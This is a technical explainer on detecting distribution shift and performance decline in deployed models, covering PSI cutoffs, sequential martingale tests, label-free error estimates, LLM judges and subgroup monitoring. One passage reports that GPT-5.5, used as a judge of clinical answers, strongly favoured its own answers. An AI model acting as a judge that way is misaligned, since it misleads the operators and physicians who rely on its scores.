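By convention, a population stability index (PSI) below 0.1 means no real change, a value between 0.1 and 0.25 calls for investigation, and a higher value may mean that the model needs rebuilding. *The Population Resemblance Statistic* (Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues, 2023) traces these cutoffs to an example in a 1994 work by Lewis, who named the index. Lewis did not derive them from an error rate or a particular size of shift, and the cutoffs do not change with the number of records.

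Potgieter and colleagues simulated a million datasets for each of several conditions to measure how often the index reaches 0.25. With 50 borrowers in ten equal categories and no change in the data, it reached 0.25 in 23.6% of datasets. With a moderate shift (a true index of 0.1), it reached 0.25 in 54.6% of datasets with 50 borrowers but only 0.03% with 500. Using the same cutoff for all portfolios therefore leads to many needless model rebuilds for small ones and almost none for larger ones.

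The cause is that random variation inflates the index. If nothing has changed, PSI for B bins and batches of n and m records approximately follows

(1/n + 1/m) × χ² with B − 1 degrees of freedom,

as Karasan and Hekimoğlu (2026), in *Statistical Properties and Power Analysis of Divergence Measures*, explain. The χ² (chi-square) distribution here has an average of B − 1. With ten bins and 100 records in each batch, the average PSI is therefore 9 × 0.02 = 0.18, so chance alone typically produces a "moderate" change. With 10,000 records in each, only 5% of values exceed 0.0034, about a thirtieth of the lower cutoff. Karasan and Hekimoğlu recommend at least 400 records per batch for thresholds calculated this way.

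### Many tests and very large samples

An analyst who checks each of a model's 200 input columns separately has to run 200 tests. Suppose the columns are independent and the analyst tests them daily at the 5% level. Even if nothing changes, the tests will produce an average of 200 × 0.05 = 10 false alarms a day. The chance of a day with no false alarms is less than one in 28,000. If the columns are related, the average is still 10, but the false alarms come in clusters.

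The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. Each column is then tested at 0.05/200 = 0.025%, and the chance of any false alarm that day is at most 5%. The correction makes each test less sensitive. In the example with 500 subscribers, the share of inactive ones would have to move by about 6.5 points instead of 3.5 to set off the alarm. The correction also covers only one day's tests, so there could still be false alarms on about 18 days a year.

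Very large samples cause a different problem, because tests raise alarms about real changes that are too small to matter. du Pisanie and colleagues give the example of a bank whose customers were 50% male when it built a model and 50.5% male in a later sample of 100,000. The KS test gives a p-value of 0.15%, which is the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least this large. The test therefore rejects the null hypothesis, although few people would consider the change important. PSI for the same change is 0.0001.

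The null hypothesis that two distributions are exactly equal is almost never true in practice, and a test will reject it given enough data. Potgieter and colleagues therefore test whether the change exceeds a tolerance that the bank sets in advance, such as five percentage points in any category. Their test raises an alarm only if there is convincing evidence that it does. The analyst still has to decide how much change matters to the model, which can't be determined from the inputs alone.

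### Tests that allow continuous checking

An ordinary statistical test is designed for one look at the data. An analyst who adds new records every hour and repeats a 5% test on the growing batch will eventually get a false alarm. Sequential tests, which date back at least to Abraham Wald's work in 1945, avoid this problem. A recent kind, the test martingale, works like a series of fair bets against the claim that nothing has changed.

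The bettor starts with 1 unit of money and can never go below zero. If nothing has changed, each bet is fair, so the expected amount after the next record equals the current amount. A bettor can't expect to get rich from fair bets, and a result called Ville's inequality puts a limit on how likely it is. Let Mₙ be the amount after n records. Then

P(Mₙ ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α.

An alarm set at 100 therefore has at most a 1% chance of ever going off falsely, no matter how long the monitoring lasts or how often anyone checks.

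For example, suppose half of a service's subscribers used to listen for more than 10 hours a month. For each new subscriber, the bettor multiplies the money by 1.5 if the person listens for more than 10 hours and by 0.5 otherwise. The bet is fair as long as both outcomes are equally likely, since the expected multiplier is 0.5 × 1.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 1. If listening rises and 20 of the next 25 subscribers listen for more than 10 hours, the money grows to 1.5²⁰ × 0.5⁵, or about 104, and the alarm goes off.

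*Protected Test-Time Adaptation via Online Entropy Matching* (2024) tested a martingale on an image classifier. The martingale's value stayed below 1 on unchanged images and rose as high as 10²⁰⁰ on the corrupted images of ImageNet-C.

The guarantee covers only false alarms, so the test can still miss changes. The bets above lose money during a long stable period, typically leaving less than a millionth of a unit after 100 subscribers, and after a later change they must win back that loss before the test can raise an alarm. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) describes a version that keeps starting new bets, which makes it more sensitive to late changes and preserves the guarantee.

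The classic version ranks each new record among all the records so far, which creates another weakness. After a change, records of the new kind join the comparison group and soon look normal. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) simulated harmful shifts early in a model's use, and many of the martingales never detected them. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (2026) describes a remedy that compares every new record with a fixed reference batch. A finite batch gives only an estimate of the old distribution, so the bets are no longer exactly fair, and the method subtracts a penalty to keep the guarantee.

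Martingale tests also assume that, if nothing has changed, the records are equally likely to arrive in any order. Traffic that differs between day and night breaks this assumption, so an alarm may reflect only the time of day.

### Window length

The evaluation batch usually covers a window of time, and its length determines which changes are easy to detect. Suppose an operator samples 100 chatbot questions an hour, and 5% normally concern recent events. That share could jump to 40% for three hours, or it could rise slowly and settle at 6%. The table shows the rise in each window, with its size in standard errors in brackets. A standard error is the typical chance variation for that many questions, and a rise of about two is just enough to be statistically significant at the 5% level.

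| Window | Questions | Three-hour spike to 40% | Lasting rise to 6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hour | 100 | 35 points (16) | 1 point (0.5) |
| One day | 2,400 | 4.4 points (9.8) | 1 point (2.2) |
| One week | 16,800 | 0.6 points (3.7) | 1 point (5.9) |

The hourly window shows the spike clearly as it happens, but chance variation hides the lasting rise. The weekly window reveals the lasting rise but dilutes the spike to less than a percentage point, so the operator may not notice it until days later. A smaller spike, to 15%, would still be clear in the hourly window but would not be visible in the weekly one.

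Operators can run short and long windows side by side, but this requires more tests and produces more false alarms. Some detectors adjust the window length automatically. ADWIN, for example, keeps lengthening its window while the data look stable and drops the older part when it differs from the newer part.

### Seasonal baselines

Many inputs change on a schedule, and a single reference batch can't represent that pattern. Suppose 30% of the questions to an office assistant concern spreadsheets on weekdays and 10% at weekends. With equal traffic every day, the weekly average is about 24%. An operator who compares each day with that average gets a false alarm every Saturday.

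A seasonal baseline compares each Saturday with earlier Saturdays. This removes the weekly false alarm and can reveal changes that the average hides. A Saturday share of 20% is closer to the weekly average than the usual Saturday share of 10%, but it is twice what the operator should expect for that day.

The drawback of a seasonal baseline is that it draws on less data. Two months contain only eight or nine Saturdays, and a two-year-old service has data from only two tax deadlines. Holidays also move from year to year. Breaking news follows no schedule, so a seasonal baseline removes much of the variation around a recency spike but leaves the spike visible.

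### Detecting changes in text

Text has no ready-made columns, so operators first have to turn it into numbers. One way is to use embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a language model calculates so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Operators can then run the kernel test and the classifier on these lists.

*Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (Seegmiller and Preum, 2026) compared several measures on English prompts sent to OpenAI models between April 2023 and May 2024. One measure, MAUVE, groups embeddings into clusters and compares how two collections of text are spread over them. A score near 1 means the collections are alike, and one near 0 means they hardly overlap. Random samples from the whole period scored 0.96 when compared with each other. Earlier and later prompts scored 0.54 on average, and prompts from different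 places about 0.05.

Perplexity, which measures how unexpected a text is to a language model, distinguished the collections poorly. Seegmiller and Preum suggest that the models had been trained on so much text that few prompts were unexpected. The low MAUVE scores also show that chatbot traffic changes considerably in normal use, so an alarm set to detect any difference from last year's prompts would probably go off constantly.

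Topic shares are easier to interpret than embeddings. Software groups questions by topic, and the operator compares each topic's share of questions with its share in an earlier period. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) proposes an alert when the Jensen-Shannon divergence between one batch and the previous one exceeds 0.05. It also proposes watching for a steady rise in questions that fit no existing group, which may belong to a new topic. The paper leaves testing these rules to future work.

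The 0.05 threshold is fairly high. With natural logarithms, the move from 80/20 to 50/50 gives a divergence of 0.051, which is barely enough to trigger an alert. A jump in recent-event questions from 5% to 40% gives 0.097, but a rise from 5% to 10% gives less than 0.005. The rule could also miss a large change that happens slowly, because it compares each batch with the one before.

*Privacy-Preserving Data Drift Detection and Recovery for Large-Scale LLM Applications* (Levit, Ledgard and colleagues, 2026) describes how Microsoft tracks properties of requests to office software with hundreds of millions of users, without letting staff read the requests. A language model labels each request by 17 properties, such as intent, subject and tone, and software measures four more, such as length and language. Only these labels leave the protected environment, and the system adds them up daily.

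To compare real requests with a test set, the system calculates a distance d for each property, based on Jensen-Shannon divergence. It then shuffles the test set's shares among the categories 50,000 times and averages the resulting distances. The score is

1 − d/(average shuffled distance),

with a minimum of 0. A score of 1 means identical shares, and 0 means that the test set is no closer to real use than a random reshuffling. A hand-made set of Excel requests scored only 0.28 overall, compared with 0.92 for a set generated to match real use. The Excel assistant's accuracy rating was 4.29 out of 5 on the old set and 3.71 on the matched one, so the old set had probably made the assistant look better than it was.

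None of the 21 properties records whether a request is about something recent. A spike of questions about an election could change the share of requests on each subject but barely change the other properties. A system meant to detect recency spikes therefore needs signals chosen for that purpose.

Query volume is the simplest of these. The operator compares the number of questions this hour with the number in the same hour of previous weeks. But volume also rises when people ask more questions on every topic, so it works best alongside a signal about content, such as the share of questions that contain time words like "today", "latest" or "just happened". If this share is normally 6% and the service gets 1,000 questions an hour, a rise to 9% is about four standard errors, which is very unlikely to be chance.

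Time words such as "today" are a crude signal that a question is about recent events, because they appear in "What should I cook today?" but not in "Has the US captured Maduro?" Checking for a sudden rise in the use of a name or phrase would catch the second question. There seems to be little published evidence on how well either signal works, so an operator would have to test both on past news events.

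None of these methods can detect concept drift, because a question keeps the same words, topic and embedding when its correct answer changes.

### How detectors compare

In the best-known comparison of detection methods, *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) altered two standard sets of small images in ten ways, for example by adding noise, rotating pictures or removing examples of one class. They measured how often each method detected the change at the 5% significance level, using between 10 and 10,000 new images. The table shows the percentage of changes that each of four methods detected. The first two rows use a Bonferroni correction.

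| Method | 10 images | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KS tests on the image model's output probabilities | 19 | 47 | 70 | 79 |
| KS tests on every pixel | 3 | 36 | 54 | 72 |
| Kernel test on the pixels | 14 | 28 | 55 | – |
| Classifier trained to tell old from new | 1 | 21 | 51 | 67 |

The best method was to test the outputs of the model already in use, which adds little work because the operator already has them. The classifier needed more data than the other methods because it must learn the difference before it can detect it. The best method detected 54% of large changes with only 20 images, but needed 10,000 to detect the same share of small changes.

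Rabanser and colleagues also detected a difference they had not created. In one dataset of handwritten digits, the sixes in the original training set lean slightly further to the right than those in the test set. The difference was real, but it did not harm the model.

Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, studied false alarms by simulating 30 days of monitoring on census records with 14 columns. When nothing had changed, PSI with a cutoff of 0.2 raised alarms on all 30 days with batches of 50 records, 29 days with 100 and 1.6 days with 200. The KS test averaged fewer than 0.5 days with alarms at every batch size. When Singh shifted people's ages by up to 20 years, the KS test detected the change on up to 90% of days and the classifier on up to 46%. The kernel test, with default settings, detected almost nothing, perhaps because a change in one column is small compared with the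 variation in the other 13.

Singh also says the Bonferroni correction substantially reduced false alarms, but the paper's detailed results show the same counts with and without it. Fourteen independent, uncorrected tests at the 5% level should have raised a false alarm on about 15 of the 30 days. The software may therefore have applied a correction in both cases, so the low counts for the KS test shouldn't be taken as typical of uncorrected tests.

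Detectors are hard to rank because most can be tuned to miss fewer changes but raise more false alarms, or the reverse. Karasan and Hekimoğlu found that with batches of 200, PSI detected 32% of simulated changes and Jensen-Shannon divergence detected 27%. But at that batch size PSI also raised false alarms up to 6.1% of the time, compared with about 4.3% for Jensen-Shannon, so some of its advantage came from a looser threshold.

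*What Changed?* (2026) adjusts each detector until it raises no false alarms on unchanged data, and only then counts misses. Most of the detectors it tested watch a stream of the model's errors, so they need labels. Two of them, DDM and EDDM, raised false alarms at every setting tried. A third, Page-Hinkley, avoided false alarms only at a threshold that missed every change in SEA, a standard artificial stream, and ADWIN missed 60% of those changes. The paper's own detector had no misses or false alarms, but took between 500 and 1,650 records to react. The people who built it also chose the tests, so other researchers would need to confirm that result.

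*Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?* (2026) reported a different result for DDM. In its tests, DDM and Page-Hinkley raised few false alarms but reacted slowly, while ADWIN detected the most changes but was more prone to false alarms. The two studies used different data and settings, so a detector's past results don't reliably predict how it will behave on a new stream.

Evidence from live systems is scarce. A review of monitoring by Naveed and colleagues found 78 sources that present an approach or tool. Of these, 45 contain no formal evaluation, 24 report offline or controlled tests, and only nine evaluate monitoring in production. An operator can partly make up for this by replaying several months of stored inputs through a detector. The alarms it raises in ordinary weeks give an estimate of its false-alarm rate, and adding changes of known size to the same data shows which changes it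 would miss.

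## Estimating whether a change does harm

A drift alarm shows that the inputs have changed, but the operator needs to know whether the outputs have got worse. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* therefore defines a harmful shift by its effect on error. If R_P is the average error on the old distribution, R_Q the average error on the new one and ε a tolerance that the operator chooses, a shift is harmful when

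R_Q > R_P + ε.

Any other shift is benign, however large. Suppose a model's error is 8% and the operator tolerates a rise of two percentage points, to 10%. The earlier move from 80/20 to 50/50 raised error to 12.5%, so it was harmful. The operator can also set a relative limit, such as a 25% rise in error, or a fixed one, such as a minimum accuracy of 80%.

Nobody knows either error exactly, so the paper's test uses labelled data to calculate, with high confidence, an upper limit for the old error and a lower limit for the new one. It raises an alarm only when the lower limit exceeds the upper limit by more than ε. For example, if the upper limit is 9% and ε is 2 percentage points, the lower limit must be above 11%. The guarantee against false alarms holds however often somebody checks. But the test needs labels, and *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision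 Systems* (2026) reports that fraud labels take 30 to 180 days to arrive. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to estimate error without labels.

### Why inputs and outputs are not enough

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, prove that no label-free method can work for every kind of shift. The argument has four premises:

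1. Two situations can have the same inputs but different correct answers.
2. An unchanged model gives the same outputs in both situations, because it receives the same inputs.
3. A method that sees only inputs and outputs therefore has the same data in both, and is equally likely to raise an alarm.
4. The model's error can be within the tolerance in one situation and beyond it in the other.

Therefore, no such method can reliably raise an alarm in the harmful situation and stay silent in the harmless one. If it raises an alarm 5% of the time in the harmless situation, it also detects the harm only 5% of the time in the harmful one, and more data of the same kind won't help.

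The clinic from the earlier outbreak example shows how this can happen. Suppose a crude rule flags every patient with a fever as ill. Before the outbreak, it is wrong about 200 of every 1,000 patients: 180 healthy people with a fever and 20 ill people without one. Then the share of patients with a fever rises from 26% to 44%. If an outbreak is the cause, the rule wrongly flags 120 healthy people and misses 80 ill ones, so its error rate is still 20%. If instead the clinic has started sending some people without a fever elsewhere, a fever still means a 31% chance of disease, and the rule is wrong about 320 of every 1,000 patients. The inputs and flags are identical in both cases, but the error rate is 20% in the first and 32% in the second.

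The argument no longer applies if an operator assumes that one of the situations won't occur, or obtains some correct answers. The table shows what each method adds.

| Method | What it adds | Harm it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Importance weighting | An assumption that the correct answer to each input is unchanged | Concept drift |
| The model's own confidence | An assumption that confidence still tracks accuracy | Confident errors |
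| Disagreement between models | An assumption that correct answers are unchanged, plus a well-trained model | Concept drift, and errors that the models share |
| Random sample of labels | Correct answers for a few cases | Harm smaller than the margin of error |
| Second language model as judge | A judge with known error rates | Errors that the judge can't recognise |
| Fixed test questions | Known answers to chosen questions | Harm on other subjects |
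| Corrections and retries | Users' reactions | Errors that users don't notice |

### The model's own confidence

Most classifiers give each possible answer a probability, and the highest probability is the model's confidence. If the model is calibrated, meaning its confidence matches how often it is right, its average confidence on new data estimates its accuracy without labels.

Garg and colleagues' method needs only a threshold:

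1. Run the model on old labelled data and count its mistakes. Suppose it makes 100 in 1,000 examples.
2. Find the confidence level that separates the 100 least confident answers from the rest, say 70%.
3. Run the model on new data. If 180 of 1,000 answers fall below 70%, the estimated error is 18%.

The answers below the threshold needn't be the wrong ones, as long as the share of answers below it stays equal to the share that are wrong. Across a range of image and text datasets, Garg and colleagues found this method two to four times as accurate as earlier ones. They also acknowledge that it must fail on some shifts, which follows from their proof.

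These estimates are unreliable when the model is miscalibrated. Suppose a model's accuracy falls from 90% to 75% on new data, but its average confidence falls only from 90% to 88%. The error estimated from average confidence is then 12%, less than half the true 25%. Garg and colleagues note that neural networks calibrated on old data rarely stay calibrated on unfamiliar data.

Data corruption can lower a confidence-based estimate of the error while the actual error rises. In the earlier churn example, the switch from hours to minutes made the model almost certain that light listeners would stay. The estimated error would therefore be close to zero, even though the predictions had become useless.

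A model's confidence can still be more informative than its inputs alone. In *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model* (2026), an indicator based on a pathology model's confidence tracked the actual decline in the model's performance more directly than changes in the images did.

### Disagreement between models

Many different models can fit the same training data about equally well. On familiar inputs they mostly agree, but on unfamiliar ones they may not, and when two models give different answers, at least one is wrong. Nguyen and colleagues built a monitoring method called D3M on this idea. It has three stages:

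1. Train: the developer trains a neural network whose last layer produces a range of plausible scores for each answer instead of a single score. The average over that range gives the deployed model's prediction.
2. Calibrate: the software draws a batch of m held-out inputs from the old data. It samples K alternative sets of predictions, calculates how often each set differs from the deployed model's, and keeps the highest rate. It repeats this for many batches to learn what is normal.
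3. Deploy: the software does the same with m new inputs. It raises an alarm if the highest disagreement rate is within the top α of the normal rates, for example the top 10%.

In symbols, the highest disagreement rate is

φ = max over k of (1/m) Σ 1[ŷᵢ⁽ᵏ⁾ ≠ ȳᵢ],

where ȳᵢ is the deployed model's answer to input i, ŷᵢ⁽ᵏ⁾ is the answer in alternative set k, and the bracket counts 1 when they differ. The calculation needs no labels, and the operator doesn't have to keep the training data.

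The theoretical guarantee covers an idealised version of the method, which searches every model that fits the old data well enough instead of sampling a few. It also assumes that each input has two possible answers and that the correct answers don't change. If the shift doesn't increase disagreement, the false-alarm rate is at most α plus a term that shrinks quickly as the training set grows. If the shift raises the highest disagreement rate above its level on old data, the method detects it with high probability, given enough new inputs. Detection can fail if the model is badly trained, because the alternative models may already disagree so much on old data that a harmful shift doesn't raise the highest disagreement rate. The detection rate then stays near the false-alarm rate however many inputs arrive.

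Disagreement can also rise without a rise in error. If the correct answers are unchanged, a rise in error does imply a rise in disagreement with at least one model that fits the old data, the true rule, provided the search includes it. Nguyen and colleagues also try to prove the reverse, but their proof requires disagreement to rise by at least twice the size of the shift in the inputs, and an inequality in the same proof shows that it can't rise by more than the size of that shift. The low false-alarm rate is therefore guaranteed only for shifts that leave disagreement unchanged. If the alternatives start to disagree on new inputs that the deployed model gets right, D3M may raise an alarm about a harmless change.

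The researchers tested D3M on three shifts known to lower accuracy: heart-disease records from different hospitals, a newly collected set of everyday photographs, and tumour slides from new hospitals. The table shows how often, in percent, three methods detected the harm with 10 and 50 new inputs. Like D3M, Detectron uses disagreement, but it needs the training data and further training during monitoring. The third method is a test on the model's outputs, the kind of test that did best in Rabanser's comparison.

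| Method | Heart, 10 | Heart, 50 | Photos, 10 | Photos, 50 | Slides, 10 | Slides, 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D3M | 38 | 69 | 40 | 74 | 89 | 99 |
| Detectron | 24 | 82 | 37 | 83 | 97 | 96 |
| Test on the model's outputs | 13 | 46 | 7 | 12 | 16 | 87 |

Both disagreement methods detected harm from very few inputs, but D3M's results were unstable. On the heart data, its detection rate fell to 25% with 20 inputs, and with 50 inputs the rate had a standard deviation of 33 points between runs.

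A detector that always raised an alarm would score 100% in that table, so Nguyen and colleagues also used hospital data to test for needless alarms. They trained a model on admissions before 2018 to predict death within 14 days, then monitored it on later half-years. The model's performance barely changed, and D3M raised fewer needless alarms than the other methods. When they trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52 and monitored it on data with growing shares of other ages, performance fell clearly and every method detected the drop.

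### A small random sample of labels

The most dependable method is to pick recent outputs at random and have someone check them. This works for every kind of shift, including concept drift, because it measures the error directly. If a share p of n checked outputs is wrong, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

If reviewers find 32 mistakes in 400 outputs, the estimated error rate is 8%, plus or minus 2.7 percentage points. Halving that margin takes four times as many outputs, which at five minutes each raises the checking time from 33 hours to 133. The outputs have to be chosen at random, because the ones users complain about are worse than average.

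Unlabelled data can stretch a small sample further. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, have a second model guess the labels for many outputs and use a few true labels to correct its bias. In its simplest form, the estimate is

error by guessed labels on the large set + (true error − error by guessed labels) on the small set.

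Suppose the second model judges 12% of 10,000 answers to be wrong. On another 400 answers, people judge 9% wrong and the model 13%, so the corrected estimate is 12 + (9 − 13) = 8%. If people and the model disagree on 20 of those 400, the margin of error is about 2.2 percentage points, compared with 2.8 for the human labels alone. This improvement is useful, but about 220 extra human labels would achieve the same.

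Zhang, Cai and colleagues tested their method on images, with one true label and 15 unlabelled images per step. The average error since the start passed the limit at step 600. Their method raised an alarm at about step 760, and a method that used only the true labels raised one at about step 800. A method that used no true labels never raised one. When they monitored a small language model, the error passed the limit at step 280, and the first two methods raised alarms at about steps 500 and 530 respectively. The alarm came earlier when the second model guessed better, after 450 steps on average with GPT-4.1 and 509 with a much smaller model.

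Poor guesses delay the alarm but don't invalidate the guarantee against false alarms. However, the guarantee used in the experiments was loose, allowing up to a 25% chance of a false alarm, and a stricter one would make the alarm slower.

### Language models as judges

Many chatbot operators have a second language model score the chatbot's answers. This judge receives the question and the answer, often with a reference answer or a list of criteria. It is much cheaper than a person and can score far more answers.

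A judge model's agreement with people depends heavily on the task. *AMA-Bench* (2026) gave a judge the correct answers to questions that test agents' memory. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) used judges to score attempts at scientific discovery. *The Alien Space of Science* (2026) used them to compare AI-written research reports, and *AppellateGen* (2026) used them to assess drafts of appeal judgments. Two of these four papers report kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

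| Task | Measure | Judge with people | People with each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking against a correct answer | Agreement | 92.7% | – |
| Scientific discovery | Kappa | 0.77–0.84 | 0.62–0.91 |
| Research reports | Agreement | 68% | 58% |
| Appeal judgments | Kappa | 0.45 | – |

The figure for research reports is based on only 50 human judgements of ten pairs. It does show that, when experts often disagree, a judge can agree with individual experts as often as they agree with each other.

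A larger medical test was less favourable. Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, had 149 US physicians compare answers from four AI systems, then gave the same comparisons to three language models as judges. These judges generally agreed with the physicians on the best system but ranked the others differently. On a scale from −1 for reversed rankings to 1 for identical ones, Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 0.47, Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 0.27 and GPT-5.5, which strongly favoured its own answers, averaged −0.20. Combining the judges gave −0.07. With only four systems, swapping two adjacent systems in a ranking changes the score by a third of a point, so the exact values mean little. The physicians agreed with each other 74% to 77% of the time.

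Running a judge twice cannot replace comparing its scores with human ratings. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites a study of two small judges whose scores were highly repeatable but only weakly related to those of a human panel.

For monitoring, a judge with steady error rates is still useful, because the operator can correct for them. Let p be the true share of wrong answers, s the share of wrong answers that the judge rejects, and f the share of right answers that it rejects by mistake. The judge then rejects a share

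J = sp + f(1 − p), which gives p = (J − f)/(s − f).

If s is 80%, f is 5% and the judge rejects 11% of answers, the true error is (0.11 − 0.05)/0.75 = 8%.

The correction fails if the shift affects the judge too. Suppose a recency spike raises the true error to 12.5%, but the judge has no more information about the event than the chatbot, so s falls to 40%. The judge then rejects 9.4% of answers, which gives a corrected error estimate of 5.8%. The operator sees an improvement even though the true error has risen by more than half.

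*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) examines which corrections still work after a shift. A correction that assumes a rejected answer has a fixed chance of being wrong fails when errors become more common, even if s and f stay the same. But s and f can change too. According to *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025), a new style of answer can change them even when the questions are identical. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) found that reusing one model's correction for another can distort accuracy estimates, and comparisons between models even more. Operators therefore need new human labels whenever the model or the questions change.

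Giving the judge the correct answer doesn't always solve the problem. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on facts that appear to have changed since training, by replacing correct reference answers with false ones and telling the judges to grade against them. On a set of questions about current facts, GPT-4o's grading accuracy fell from 97.1% to 64.3% when the replacement was a random answer of the same type, and from 98.0% to 89.6% when it was plausible. Judges often rejected answers that matched the reference. GPT-5 lost at most 2.4 points on these questions. The effect was smaller for facts that change quickly, perhaps because judges hold weaker beliefs about them, so the results with random replacements probably overstate the danger for news.

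A stale record can mislead an LLM judge as well as the system it is checking, because some judges follow the record over the evidence in front of them. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026) tested whether judges could catch answers that cited an internet standard after a newer one had replaced it. From the two documents alone, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 each caught 23 of 24 such answers, and Claude Opus 4.5 caught 17. Adding a line from an incomplete record that listed the old standard as still in force reduced the counts to 1, 9 and 9 respectively. A warning that the record was incomplete restored most of the lost catches but also brought back false alarms.

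### Dated questions and users' reactions

An operator can also ask a fixed set of questions every day and compare the replies with stored answers. Each stored answer needs dates showing when it is valid. For "Who is president of Venezuela?", the entry "Nicolás Maduro" should stop counting as a full answer on January 3, 2026. Scoring questions with changed answers separately helps identify why scores fall. If they fall only on those questions, the system's knowledge is probably out of date. If they also fall on questions about unchanged facts, something else is wrong.

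Test questions should be worded the way users type them. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) studied cases in which a model gave an outdated answer although it had also learned the newer one. Putting a date before the question led the model to give the newer answer in 61% to 81% of these cases. A test that begins each question with "As of December 2026" would therefore overstate accuracy for users who leave out the date.

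Dates are also useful for checking the judge. Shah and colleagues asked the judge about the same cited standard but gave a date before the standard was replaced, when the answer was still correct. In a pilot, this exposed a model that objected to almost every old citation whatever date it was given, so its high detection rate had not come from comparing dates.

Users' corrections and retries reflect real questions and arrive within minutes. An operator can count replies such as "that's wrong", repeated questions and requests for a new answer. But users correct only the errors they notice. Suppose they correct 20% of wrong answers on familiar subjects and 2% on breaking news. If a chatbot gives 500 wrong answers on familiar subjects, users correct 100 of them. If a spike then adds 500 wrong answers about the news, users correct only ten of those, so errors double while corrections rise by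 10%.

Corrections can also rise because users' standards have risen, or because users reject true answers that surprise them. There seems to be little published evidence on how well corrections and retries match expert judgement. Operators can measure this by having experts check random samples of conversations with and without corrections.

### Harm to small groups

A sample large enough to estimate the average error rate can be far too small to detect harm to a particular group. Suppose 2% of a chatbot's questions are in Hindi and the error rate on them rises from 10% to 30%. If nothing else changes, the overall error rate rises by only 0.02 × 20 = 0.4 points. A random sample of 400 answers would not reveal that rise, because its margin of error is 2.7 points. It would also contain only about eight answers in Hindi, too few to detect the increase within that group.

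To measure a 30% error rate within five percentage points, the operator needs about 323 labelled answers from the group. Because the group makes up 2% of traffic, a random sample of all traffic would need about 16,000 answers (323/0.02) to include that many. If the operator samples the group directly, 323 answers are enough, but the operator then has to weight each group by its share of traffic when calculating the overall error.

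The number of labels needed grows with the number of groups. Twenty groups need about 6,500 labels per check. If the operator uses a Bonferroni correction to limit false alarms across all of them, keeping the same five-point margin takes about 770 labels per group, or 15,400 in total. Combining 5 age bands, 2 sexes and 10 hospitals makes 100 groups, and even those may not isolate a fault that affects, for example, only people with one version of an app.

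A language model used as a judge can score more answers from each group, but its error rates may differ between groups. For example, it might catch 80% of wrong answers in English but far fewer in Hindi, so correcting its scores requires human labels from each group.

Some groups are so small that even a larger budget won't provide enough cases. A hospital that sees 50 patients with a rare disease each month needs more than six months to collect 323 cases. It can accept a wider margin of error, or pool the disease with similar ones and risk hiding the harm again.

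## How organisations scan for trouble and respond

Drift tests and error estimates are useful only if somebody runs them, reads the results and has the authority to act. The table sets out the eight steps of this work for a company that runs its own model. The job titles are illustrative, and in a small company one engineer may do everything. The last column draws on the 2026 review by Naveed and colleagues, who recorded how automated each activity is.

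| Step | What happens | Who does it | How automatic it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log inputs and outputs | Software stores each request, the data the model received and its answer | Software engineers set it up | Partly |
| Check data quality | Software tests new data against rules | Data engineers write the rules | Checks run automatically, but people write most rules |
| Watch drift and volume | Software compares recent data and traffic with a baseline | Machine-learning and operations engineers choose baselines and thresholds | Comparisons run automatically, set-up only partly |
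| Scan outside events | Staff list news, launches and suppliers' changes that could affect the data | Product managers, purchasing staff and subject experts | Not covered |
| Raise an alert | Software notifies the engineer on call | Engineers set the rules for alerts | Fully |
| Find the cause | People inspect logs, compare groups of users and trace data back to their source | The engineer on call, with data engineers and subject experts | Mostly manual |
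| Act | Someone repairs, rolls back, retrains or restricts the system | The team that owns the faulty part, with the system owner's approval | Blocking bad output is automatic, retraining partly so |
| Record what happened | Someone writes down the cause, the response and the result | Whoever led the investigation | Not covered |

Naveed and colleagues divide monitoring into six stages: define, observe, detect, notify, analyse and respond. These stages don't include scanning outside events or recording lessons.

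The log limits what anyone can find out later about a failure. For a chatbot, a useful log entry includes the question, the search terms, a copy of each page the system retrieved, the answer, the time and the model version. Pages may change after the system retrieves them, so without the copies engineers may be unable to tell whether a wrong answer about an election came from a bad page or from the model misreading a good one.

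### Scanning outside events

In their 2025 survey of 94 studies, Leest and colleagues give an example of an alert that an engineer can't interpret without outside information. A shopping site's logs show a sudden drop in page visits from younger users, which triggers a drift alert on a model that predicts which customers will leave. If a marketing campaign aimed at older shoppers has temporarily skewed the traffic, the engineer can wait. If a competitor's flash sale has changed how younger people shop, the model needs retraining. If a change to a table's format has damaged the data, the pipeline needs repair. To find out which happened, the engineer needs the marketing calendar, news about competitors and the pipeline's error logs.

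An event calendar is a simple way to organise such information. Some entries come from the company itself, such as product launches, price changes and campaigns. Others come from suppliers, who may announce a new model version or a renamed column. Holidays and elections have known dates, but breaking news doesn't, so people or software have to watch headlines and trending names, and for a chatbot they have to spot news within the hour.

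Each entry should record which inputs are expected to change, in which direction and for how long. The campaign for older shoppers is expected to reduce younger users' share of visits by bringing in more older people, without reducing the number of visits younger users make. If that number halves, the campaign is a poor explanation even though the dates match.

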